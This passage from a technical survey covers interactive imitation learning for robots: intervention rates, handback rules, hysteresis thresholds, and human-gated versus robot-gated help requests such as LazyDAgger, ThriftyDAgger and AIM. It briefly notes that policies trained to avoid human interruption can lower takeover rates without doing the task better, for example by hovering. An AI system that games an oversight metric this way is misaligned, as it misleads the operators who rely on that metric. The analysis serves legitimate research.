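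On a simple peg-insertion task, the full method reached 100% success in eight minutes of training. Without the penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. Without imitation, it reached only 20%. Imitation evidently contributed most to the success rate and the penalty made learning faster, though the team ran this comparison on only this one task.

### What a falling intervention rate shows

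If the operator's standards and the starting conditions stay the same, a falling intervention rate means that the policy gives the operator less reason to step in. Whether it also means that the robot is better at the task depends on what the operator would interrupt. A policy that is almost never interrupted must be close to the best if the operator objects to every action noticeably worse than the best one, but it may only be avoiding crashes if the operator objects to nothing else.

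The takeover rate is even less informative when the policy is trained to lower it. A robot that learns from demonstrations or task rewards isn't specifically trained to avoid takeovers, so a drop in the rate is at least some evidence of improvement. RLIF and RIFT directly train the policy to avoid interruption, including in ways that don't help it do the task. Safety violations showed a similar pattern in *GAINS*. When Zhang and colleagues removed an adjustment that helped the value function learn from success, violations fell, but the policy became too cautious to finish the task and its success rate dropped by 30.7%.

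The rate can also fall because another part of the system has taken over the operator's job. *UniIntervene* (2026) subtracts a penalty for each human intervention from the task reward and trains a separate module to decide when the robot needs an intervention. Fewer human takeovers would then show that the whole system needs less human help, but the policy itself might be no better.

The measured reduction in interventions also depends on the unit. In the backpack task, the operator took over 17 times with Q-OIL and 36 times without the bonus, a reduction of 53%. The share of steps under operator control fell by only 28%, because interventions with Q-OIL were longer on average. The number of takeovers is a better measure of how often the operator had to react, while the share of steps is a better measure of how much of the work they did.

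Measuring success without help avoids most of these problems. Pronovost and colleagues switch off the simulated operator for their main tests, which showed them that RLIF's lander was not landing. On a real robot, where letting a policy fail may be unsafe, Zhang and colleagues count every episode with an intervention as a failure. If a robot completes 80 of 100 episodes but has help in 30 of those, its score is 50%. A robot can't raise this score by hovering, but the score may be too low, since the robot might have completed some of the 30 alone, and a more cautious operator would lower it further.

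## Handing control back to the robot

An intervention ends when the operator gives control back to the robot. The timing affects safety, because the robot may still be in a position that its policy can't handle. It also determines the length and content of the recorded correction, and the state from which the policy resumes.

In the example of the drifting car, the driver takes over at offset 3 and returns control at the center, which gives labels for three states. If the driver let go after one step, at offset 2 heading inward, the recording would contain only one label. The policy would then have to bring the car back and line it up with the lane without having been shown how, and the driver might have to take over again. Holding the wheel for another 50 steps in the center would be safe, but it would add 50 labels for something the policy can already do.

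### Rules for returning control

| The intervention ends when | What the correction contains | Where the policy resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The operator judges the state safe | The rescue, often with some routine work | Wherever the operator stops |
| The robot is through the bottleneck | Mostly the difficult part | Just past the difficult part |
| The policy's actions match the operator's | Mostly steps on which they disagreed | Where the policy would have done much the same |
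| The task is finished | The rescue and all the remaining work | It doesn't |
| The current stage is finished, and the episode stops | The rescue and the rest of that stage | At the start of a new episode |

HG-DAgger lets the operator decide when to hand control back. In practice, this can resemble the bottleneck rule, since the operators described by Mandlekar and colleagues tend to hand back control once the robot is past the hard part. The scripted experts in *TimelyDAgger* always finished the task themselves.

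It is hard to judge whether a state is safe, because it has to be safe with the policy in control. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *LazyDAgger* that an operator who gives up control has to guess how the robot will behave next.

### One threshold or two

Software that decides when to switch has a different problem. Suppose it gives the operator control whenever a risk score is 0.5 or more and returns control whenever the score is lower. If the score hovers around 0.5, control flips back and forth:

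| Step | Risk score | One threshold (0.5) | Two thresholds (take at 0.5, return below 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Robot | Robot |
| 2 | 0.55 | Operator | Operator |
| 3 | 0.48 | Robot | Operator |
| 4 | 0.52 | Operator | Operator |
| 5 | 0.47 | Robot | Operator |
| 6 | 0.51 | Operator | Operator |
| 7 | 0.40 | Robot | Operator |
| 8 | 0.25 | Robot | Operator |
| 9 | 0.15 | Robot | Robot |

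With one threshold, control changes hands six times, and each intervention lasts a single step. With two, there is one intervention of seven steps. This use of separate thresholds is called hysteresis. A thermostat does the same when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. (The table simplifies by assuming that the scores don't depend on who is in control.)

Hoque and colleagues measure the operator's burden as

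L × (number of switches) + (number of operator actions),

where L is the time one switch takes, in units of one action. The burden in the table is 6L + 3 with one threshold and 2L + 7 with two, so two thresholds are less work whenever L is above 1. L is large for someone who has to stop other work and walk over to the robot. It is much smaller for an operator who is already watching with a hand near the controls, as in human gating.

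### LazyDAgger

LazyDAgger is a robot-gated method based on an earlier one, SafeDAgger. In SafeDAgger, a neural network predicts whether the robot's action would differ from the operator's by more than a set limit, and the software uses this prediction both to request help and to end it. During an intervention, however, the software can see what the operator actually does. LazyDAgger therefore compares the operator's action with the one the policy proposes, and returns control when

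distance(policy's action, operator's action) < β_R.

The limit β_R is meant to be lower than β_H, the limit for requesting help. β_R was a tenth of β_H in two of the three simulated locomotion tasks and half of β_H in the other. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the operator's actions as the robot executes them, so that the corrections cover more states.

LazyDAgger switched control 46% to 79% less often than SafeDAgger in tests with trained policies as the operators, and it performed at least as well. When it used the prediction to decide when to end interventions, it performed worse on two of the three tasks. But fewer switches did not always mean less work for the operator. LazyDAgger's burden was lower on one task regardless of how long a switch took, but on the other two it was lower only if a switch took longer than about four actions on one and eight on the other.

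A person supervised the physical test, in which a robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. The policies did not learn during this test.

| | Successes in ten trials | Switches | Operator actions | Robot actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 0 | – | – | 119 |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

SafeDAgger's interventions lasted little more than one action on average, which was too short to get the cloth through the alignment stage, while LazyDAgger's lasted about four. The improvement probably came from LazyDAgger comparing real actions instead of relying on a prediction. It isn't evidence for hysteresis, because Hoque and colleagues set the two limits equal in the physical test.

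Engineers have to set both limits by hand and rerun the experiment with an operator after each adjustment. *ThriftyDAgger* sets its limits automatically from an intervention budget. On a simulated peg-insertion task, its interventions after training were longer than those of earlier methods, and the robot succeeded more often.

Agreement can also be the wrong test. An operator who grasps a cup from the left may never agree with a policy that would grasp it from the right, even if the policy could complete the grasp on its own. The two can also agree by chance, for instance when both lower the gripper just before the policy would close it too early.

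### Separate tests for taking and returning control

*AutoIntervene* compares the policy's plan with successful runs instead of with the operator's current action. The software stores moments from the training trajectories, each with its camera images and the 40 actions that followed. It finds the stored moments that look most like the present one and calculates two scores. Visual support measures how well the images match, and action risk measures how far the planned actions are from the stored ones. A plan passes if its support is high enough and its risk is low enough.

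The tests for taking and returning control differ:

| | Taking control from the policy | Returning control to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stored moments searched | Those near the current stage | All of them |
| Cutoff for each score | Worst 5% of scores from held-out demonstrations | Worst 30% |
| Checks per second | 5 | 30 |
| Result needed | Two failures in a row | Two passes in a row |

The software searches more widely during an intervention because the operator may have completed a stage or undone one. The stricter cutoff creates the hysteresis, because a plan just good enough for the policy to keep control is often not good enough for the policy to regain it.

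The team tested this while a robot opened a box. They moved the box five centimeters in ten runs and left it in place in ten others. They counted a return of control to the robot as correct if it came after the operator restored the box and guided the gripper to the lid. In the table, recall is the share of due returns that took place, and precision is the share of returns that were correct.

| Monitor | Return recall | Return precision | Undisturbed runs interrupted |
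|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| AutoIntervene without action risk | 56% | 56% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 0% | No returns | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, short wait | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| RND-DAgger, longer wait | 75% | 12% | 90% |

LazyDAgger never returned control because the policy and the operator kept disagreeing during the recovery. RND-DAgger scores how unfamiliar a state is and uses the same threshold to hand control to the operator and to return it, so a small rise in the score after a return could send control straight back to the operator. The result without action risk shows that a familiar-looking scene isn't enough to justify returning control, since the policy's plan may still be wrong.

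The perfect scores come from one task and one kind of disturbance. A monitor that was right on only 75% of returns would still have about a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right. The team also adapted the competing methods to its own robot, and those methods might do better elsewhere.

### How long an intervention should last

According to *AutoIntervene*, an operator who switches control by hand can keep it after the robot has recovered, and the extra steps then dilute the correction. This is plausible given the team's training method, in which new corrections always make up a third of the training examples. If 40% of the operator's steps come after the robot has recovered, the useful steps make up only 20% of training instead of 33%. HG-DAgger usually adds all corrections to one dataset, so the extra steps reduce the useful steps' share by less.

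Across seven tasks, two rounds with automatic switching took an average of 123 seconds of operator control and raised success to 80.0%. Manual switching took 180 seconds and raised success to 68.6%. But the software also triggered the takeovers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the handback. When the robot packed a towel in a box, automatic switching used more operator time than manual switching (112 seconds against 83) and still gave better results (84% against 60%), so shorter recordings can't explain that difference. A fairer test would be to cut the ends off the manual recordings and train again.

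Reinforcement learning adds another reason to keep interventions short. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe HIL-SERL, a system that learns tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard. They warn against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, because these make the value function too optimistic, particularly early in training, and can make learning unstable.

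Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for success, reduced by 1% for each step it takes. If the operator always takes over when the card is misaligned and finishes the job in 50 steps, the estimated value of the misaligned state can rise to about 0.61. The estimate can be this high even if the policy would almost never succeed from there, because the operator's takeovers leave few failures in the data to bring it down. A short correction followed by an autonomous attempt would provide evidence of how well the policy does on its own.

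Luo and colleagues also found that the policy improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. Both observations come from their experience with the system, and they did not report an experiment comparing long and short interventions. The advice is compatible with the cloth experiment, where SafeDAgger's interventions were too short. A correction should be long enough to get past the difficulty but usually doesn't need to include the rest of the task.

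### When switching back is worth the cost

Banik and Hovakimyan treat the handback as a question of cost. Let D be the expected future cost with the robot in control minus the expected future cost with the person in control. Switching costs the person h and the robot a. In their model, a person who has control gives it back only if

D < −(h + a).

Having the robot in control must therefore save more than the two switching costs combined. The person overrides the robot once D reaches h/p, where p is the person's tendency to override.

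In their simulation, h was 0.3 and a was 0.2, on a scale that grows with the distance from the target. With p = 0.7, the person takes over when the penalty for robot control would be at least 0.43 higher than for their own, and hands back only when it would be over 0.5 lower. In between, whoever has control keeps it. This hysteresis results from the switching penalty and doesn't have to be added separately.

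The time remaining also matters. If robot control reduces the total penalty by 0.05 per step and switching adds 0.5, a handback is worthwhile only with more than ten steps to go. Closer to the end, the operator might as well finish the task.

The simulated task was to bring a drone down to a set altitude in 30 steps. Under the model's policy, a person in control would hand control back at around step 21. The policy's average cost over 1,000 runs was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human kept control throughout and 45.6 when the drone was always autonomous. A rule with a single error threshold had the highest average cost, at 55.3. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switches, but the rule switched only 0.92 times per run, about half as often as their policy, so the problem was probably when it switched.

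This simulation used a computed controller in place of a human, and the software had all the costs in advance. The model also covers only the current run, but during training a handback also tests whether the policy can continue, and that information may outweigh the cost of switching.

### Failing again after the handback

The policy may repeat its mistake if the operator returns control close to where it went wrong, because it usually hasn't been retrained yet. A state that looks safe to the operator may still be unlike anything in the policy's training data.

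*Body and Soul* (2026) counts such failures in a system where an AI model, instead of a person, supervises the robot's policy. Of 35 failed attempts at a skill, the system recovered 11 after an intervention. In five cases, the policy could not find or select its target after getting control back. The supervisor intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that the robot completed neither alone nor with supervision, but the corrective grasp, the retry or the handback then went wrong. A human operator might make better corrections, but the policy would still have to continue from the state the operator left.

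An old action chunk can cause a similar failure. The policy in *RaC* predicts 60 actions, or one second of movement, and executes 30 before planning again. If an operator took over after the tenth action and the software later resumed the same chunk, the robot would spend a third of a second carrying out a plan made for its earlier position. On their single-arm robot, Ai and colleagues discard the old plan and also clear the stored observations, so that images from before the takeover aren't mixed with new ones.

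Confusion about who has control is another risk. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends making it obvious whether the automation has resumed, so that people can't forget to switch back or think they have when they haven't. An operator who forgets leaves the robot idle, and the software may store the idle steps as corrections.

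### Ending the episode instead

The *RaC* protocol avoids the handback by ending the episode as soon as the operator has moved the robot back to a familiar position and demonstrated the current stage. To help the operator find one, the software overlays the camera view with a heatmap of where the grippers went in the original demonstrations.

RaC ends the episode because later stages depend on earlier ones. When the robot hangs a shirt, it puts one side of the collar on the hanger and then the other. If the operator has done the first side neatly, the robot starts the second from a state it might seldom reach on its own, so corrections from there may not help when it works alone. Ending the episode also ensures that every takeover starts from a state the policy reached by itself, which brings the data closer to DAgger's.

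In a simulated assembly task, ending the episode after each intervention gave better results for the same amount of data than letting the policy continue. Operators in this comparison did not have to make a recovery by moving the robot back first, so it tests the effect of ending the episode separately from the effect of requiring a recovery. When recoveries were required, they made up a third to a half of the operator's steps. When they were optional, they made up about a quarter at most, and only about a tenth in some later data.

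On the real shirt task, the policy succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on five hours of data. An earlier system reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations, though it used a different model.

Ending the episode after each intervention leaves little data for the later stages at first. A policy that completes each of five stages 60% of the time reaches the last stage in only 13% of episodes, compared with 66% if it completes each stage 90% of the time. Someone also has to reset the scene after every intervention. Ai and colleagues let the policy continue instead and still reached at least 90% success on every task, so ending the episode isn't always necessary.

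*Recova* (2026) also ends the episode after a successful recovery, but the robot then resumes the task as a new attempt. A run with one rescue halfway through counts as two episodes, so the takeover rate per episode can look lower than if the whole run counted as one.

### Handbacks chosen by people

The precision and recall figures in *AutoIntervene* apply only to handbacks chosen by software. The study measured how long people kept control when they switched manually but did not score the timing of their handbacks. In the physical test of LazyDAgger, a person made the corrections, but software ended them.

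In Ai and colleagues' experiments, operators decided when to return control to the robot. Over four rounds, the total duration of takeovers per episode fell faster than their number, so the average takeover became shorter. The drop was roughly a quarter, but this is only an estimate from figures averaged over eight tasks. Operators may have learned to hand back control sooner, or the remaining problems may have been quicker to fix. Ai and colleagues did not compare early with late handbacks.

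*Q-OIL* found that about 30% of interventions left the robot further from the goal, which is the most direct evidence on how well people hand back control. Some of those interventions may still have improved the robot's chance of success by backing it away from a bad grasp.

Researchers could run a more direct test in a simulator. They could save the state at every step of a human intervention, let the policy try to finish the task from each state, and compare its success rate at the step where the person returned control with the rates just before and after. They could then train on corrections cut off at different steps to see whether the best step for returning control is also the best step for ending the recording.

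## Human gating compared with robots that ask for help

Human gating only works if someone watches the robot the whole time. If a robot needs help for six minutes of each hour, its operator spends the other 54 just watching. A robot that asked for help exactly when it needed it would free those 54 minutes, and one person could in principle look after ten robots. But the robot has to base its requests on an estimate of how well it is doing, and that estimate can be wrong in the same situations where its actions are wrong.

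Someone who supervises several robots also has to decide which one most needs help. Swamy, Reddy and Levine (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, point out that people lose this ability as the number of robots grows. Their software learns from a person's choices among a few robots, then uses what it learned to pick robots from a larger fleet. This helped people in a simulated navigation task with 12 participants. Attention can lapse even with a single robot, as when people absorbed in a second task interrupted Mangalindan and Srivastava's grocery robot less often.

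### ThriftyDAgger's novelty and risk tests

The robot gate in *ThriftyDAgger* uses two tests, and the robot asks for help if its state fails either one. The novelty test is much like HG-DAgger's doubt and measures how widely the actions proposed by five networks vary. The risk test uses a value function Q that estimates the robot's chance of reaching the goal by itself, slightly discounted for time:

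risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a).

The tests catch different problems. If a robot often wedges a ring against the side of a peg, that state becomes familiar, so its networks may agree even though its chance of success is low. On a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, the trained policy succeeded in 73 of 100 trials with both tests and in 49 with either one alone.

With an intervention budget of 1%, the software sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed it. Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, object that the robot then asks for help at a fixed rate, however well it performs. Another drawback is that the risk estimate needs data from attempts the robot makes without help. On the ring task, the robot made ten such attempts after every 2,000 training steps, apparently in addition to the training budget.

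A real person held the human gate in the single-robot comparisons. Both gates had the same number of robot steps on each task, but not the same number of human actions:

| Task | Gate | New human actions | Successful training episodes | Success alone after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring on peg (simulated) | Human | 1,705 | 83 of 83 | 57 of 100 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 4,153 | 76 of 86 | 73 of 100 |
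| Block stacking (simulated) | Human | 2,858 | 124 of 125 | 56 of 100 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 4,196 | 111 of 120 | 52 of 100 |
| Cable routing (real robot) | Human | 301 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 15 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 347 | 19 of 21 | 12 of 15 |

ThriftyDAgger clearly did better on the ring task, but it used 2.4 times as many corrections, which could explain much of its advantage. On block stacking, it used more corrections and did no better. During training, the human gate did better on every task. In total, 1 of 228 training episodes failed with a person watching, compared with 21 of 227 when the robot had to ask for help.

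### One person and three robots

The user study in *ThriftyDAgger* tested the situation robot gates are meant for. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots on the ring task, using each of four gates for 350 steps. With the robot gates, they played a card-matching game until a chime called them to a robot. With HG-DAgger, they had no game and watched all three robots, deciding for themselves when to step in.

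| Average per person | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Time spent operating a robot | 533 s | 448 s | 415 s | 365 s |

Participants played a game while supervising the robots, which completed 80% more tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with HG-DAgger. Participants rated mental demand and frustration lower with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots under HG-DAgger, and SafeDAgger kept interrupting their game.

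This is good evidence against asking one person to watch three robots. But the human gate tied with LazyDAgger and did better than SafeDAgger, so it doesn't show that robots should always decide when to ask for help. The study also can't show which gate's corrections would train the best policy, because the number of human actions varied and the study counted tasks completed under supervision.

### Learning the human's takeover rule

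The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), from *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, tries to predict when a person would take over. An expert first supervises two episodes as a human gate. The software then trains a score Q that should be −1 for the expert's action in each recorded state, and +1 for the robot's current action if the two differ by more than a set amount ε:

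loss = (Q(s, a_h) + 1)² + f × (Q(s, a_r) − 1)²,

where a_h is the expert's action and a_r the robot's, and f is 1 if their squared difference exceeds ε and 0 otherwise. A second loss passes the scores back to earlier steps, as in Proxy Value Propagation, so that the robot can ask before it makes the mistake. The robot asks for help when its action scores above a threshold, initially the top 5% of scores in its own data, and takes control back once the two actions are close again.

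When the robot learns to match the expert in a state, its action there stops getting the +1 label and the score falls. An ensemble's disagreement doesn't directly measure whether the robot matches the expert. In a simple driving test, AIM had stopped asking for help by 4,000 steps, while ThriftyDAgger was still asking near the traffic cones and a roadblock.

No people took part in the experiments. A trained network played the expert, and under the human gates it took over by a fixed rule based on the difference between actions. The budget was 2,000 "expert-involved steps", meaning steps on which the expert had to pay attention. For a human gate, that is every step. For a robot gate, it is only the steps under expert control. The main driving results were:

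| Gate | Expert actions | Total steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (simulated human gate) | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| Proxy Value Propagation (simulated human gate) | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

AIM needed the expert on 24% of its steps, whereas a human gate would have required someone to watch every step. The paper claims a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger, which seems to refer to success rates, since AIM's 82% is about 41% higher than ThriftyDAgger's 58%. The reduction in expert data was larger in a small navigation game, where AIM reached 63% success with 400 expert actions, compared with 42% for ThriftyDAgger with 2,000 and 20% for HG-DAgger with 200.

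The comparison gave each method the same amount of human attention, but not the same number of expert actions or robot steps. In the driving test, AIM had twice as many expert actions as HG-DAgger and nearly four times as many robot steps. A separate test matched the number of expert actions and trained new policies from scratch on the corrections each gate had collected. In that test, AIM's corrections were about as useful as those from Proxy Value Propagation's simulated human gate. AIM's advantage over human gating therefore seems to come from collecting more corrections per hour of attention rather than better ones.

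Real people may be harder to imitate than the simulated expert, which took over by much the same rule that AIM is built to learn. Participants in *Q-OIL* responded more to lost progress than to single bad actions. The simulated expert could also take over instantly. If each of four cars needed help 24% of the time, independently of the others, at least two would need it at once about a quarter of the time, and a car in traffic can't wait its turn for help.

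### Newer signals for VLAs

Newer gates for VLAs don't use an ensemble. *Reward-DAgger* uses a separate model that estimates progress from camera images and the text instruction. The robot asks for help if progress drops sharply over 75 steps or stays flat over 225, which is closer to how people in *Q-OIL* behaved. With the same settings on four real tasks and human operators making the corrections, average success rose from 49% to 64%, compared with 53% for ThriftyDAgger and 55% for a gate based on a diffusion policy's own loss. Each method was allowed the same number of expert actions, but the experiment didn't include a human gate. Zhao and colleagues instead monitor the features that pass from a VLA's vision-language part to the part that generates actions, and the robot asks for help when these no longer resemble features from successful demonstrations. With equal numbers of expert actions,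 their TimelyDAgger usually beat a simulated "human" gate triggered by failure. Gates that depend on a particular policy can need recalibration whenever that policy changes, and three of those tested in *Reward-DAgger* needed 50 new runs after every round. The progress model doesn't need this recalibration, but it reacts only after something has visibly gone wrong.

### Faults that the robot's confidence misses

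One driving example from the AIM experiments shows how a confidence signal can fail. The car in front turned sharply right, and the expert took over to prevent a collision. The ensemble's uncertainty stayed below its threshold because its networks agreed on a dangerous action. On a later curve, the uncertainty was high although the car was driving well.

In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) measured how well alarms match human judgment on four robot-arm tasks. The score was the number of states that both the alarm and a person marked as failures, divided by the number that either marked. ThriftyDAgger scored between 0.04 and 0.20, and the researchers' own alarm scored between 0.21 and 0.32. If the person and the alarm mark the same number of states, a score of 0.20 means that only a third of the alarm's marks match the person's.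 Some of the mismatch comes from timing, since an alarm that sounds slightly early also lowers the score.

The person's marks are imperfect too, because people miss faults, as they did in Wang and colleagues' shape-sorting experiment. But a person can recognize a spilled drink or a trapped cable without training data on that failure, while an alarm must be trained to detect failures or rely on a substitute such as novelty. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists "immature uncertainty-triggered intervention" among the persistent gaps in robot manipulation safety.

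### An alarm with a person in charge

The two gates can also work together. In Liu and colleagues' system, an alarm calls a person to watch, and that person decides whether to take over. A learned model predicts many possible futures ten steps ahead, and a classifier trained on the moments before past interventions checks whether they look like failures. By the third round, the real robots succeeded 92.5% of the time at packing coffee pods and 82.9% at assembling gears. ThriftyDAgger, with about as many interventions, reached 57.5% and 70%. The new alarm had a slight advantage in this comparison because a person watched throughout its first round.

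*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended this to 12 simulated and 10 real tasks, with five human operators. People again watched everything in the first round, then stepped in only when called in the next two. The success rate with human help available stayed above 95%. The researchers did not compare this with three rounds of constant watching.

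Their alarm becomes less sensitive on tasks where people intervene less, which saves effort as the policy improves but could also hide faults. After the first round, people watch only when the alarm goes off, so a fault that doesn't trigger it leads to no intervention. The lower intervention rate could then make the alarm even less sensitive, even if the policy has not improved. Occasional checks at random moments would guard against this. Luijkx and colleagues build such checks into their gate, which lets a team choose what share of failures should trigger a request. The robot also shows its plan when it asks for help, so the teacher can approve a good one. Approving plans works better for decisions such as where to grasp an object than for 50 joint commands a second.

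A person can also keep watching and use the alarm as a reminder. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. Participants also had to check objects the robot had detected, and they decided for themselves whether to act on an alert. The learned alerts depended on both how well the robot would do alone and how much human help was likely to add.

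| Per ten-minute session | No alerts | Fixed-rule alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by a useful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The sessions without alerts used human gating, with real people deciding when to take over. Adding learned alerts increased the area explored by 19% and reduced workload. No policy was learning from the interventions, so the study provides no evidence about training data. People found the alerts most helpful when they were busy checking objects, and someone with nothing else to do might gain less.

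Alarms can also make people less watchful. If an attentive operator catches 80% of faults and an alarm independently catches 60%, together they catch 92%. If the operator comes to rely on the alarm and catches only 20% of the faults it misses, the total falls to 68%, less than the attentive operator would catch alone.

### Choosing a gate

A human gate is the better choice early in training, when the team has little data for calibrating an alarm and the policy fails in ways nobody has listed. AIM therefore starts with a period of human gating, as do both of the alarms that call a person to watch. A human gate is also better when a missed fault could injure someone or break something expensive, provided that each operator watches only one robot and can react in time. In that case, an alarm is worth adding if the operator keeps watching.

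Letting robots decide when to ask for help makes more sense for a fleet of fairly competent robots that can stop and wait safely, such as arms sorting parts behind a barrier, especially when failures do little harm and operators have other work to do. The team should first run the robots' alarm silently while people watch, and count how many of the people's takeovers it would have missed. If it misses few, people can stop watching continuously but keep the power to take over at any time, with random checks to show whether the alarm still works after each retraining.
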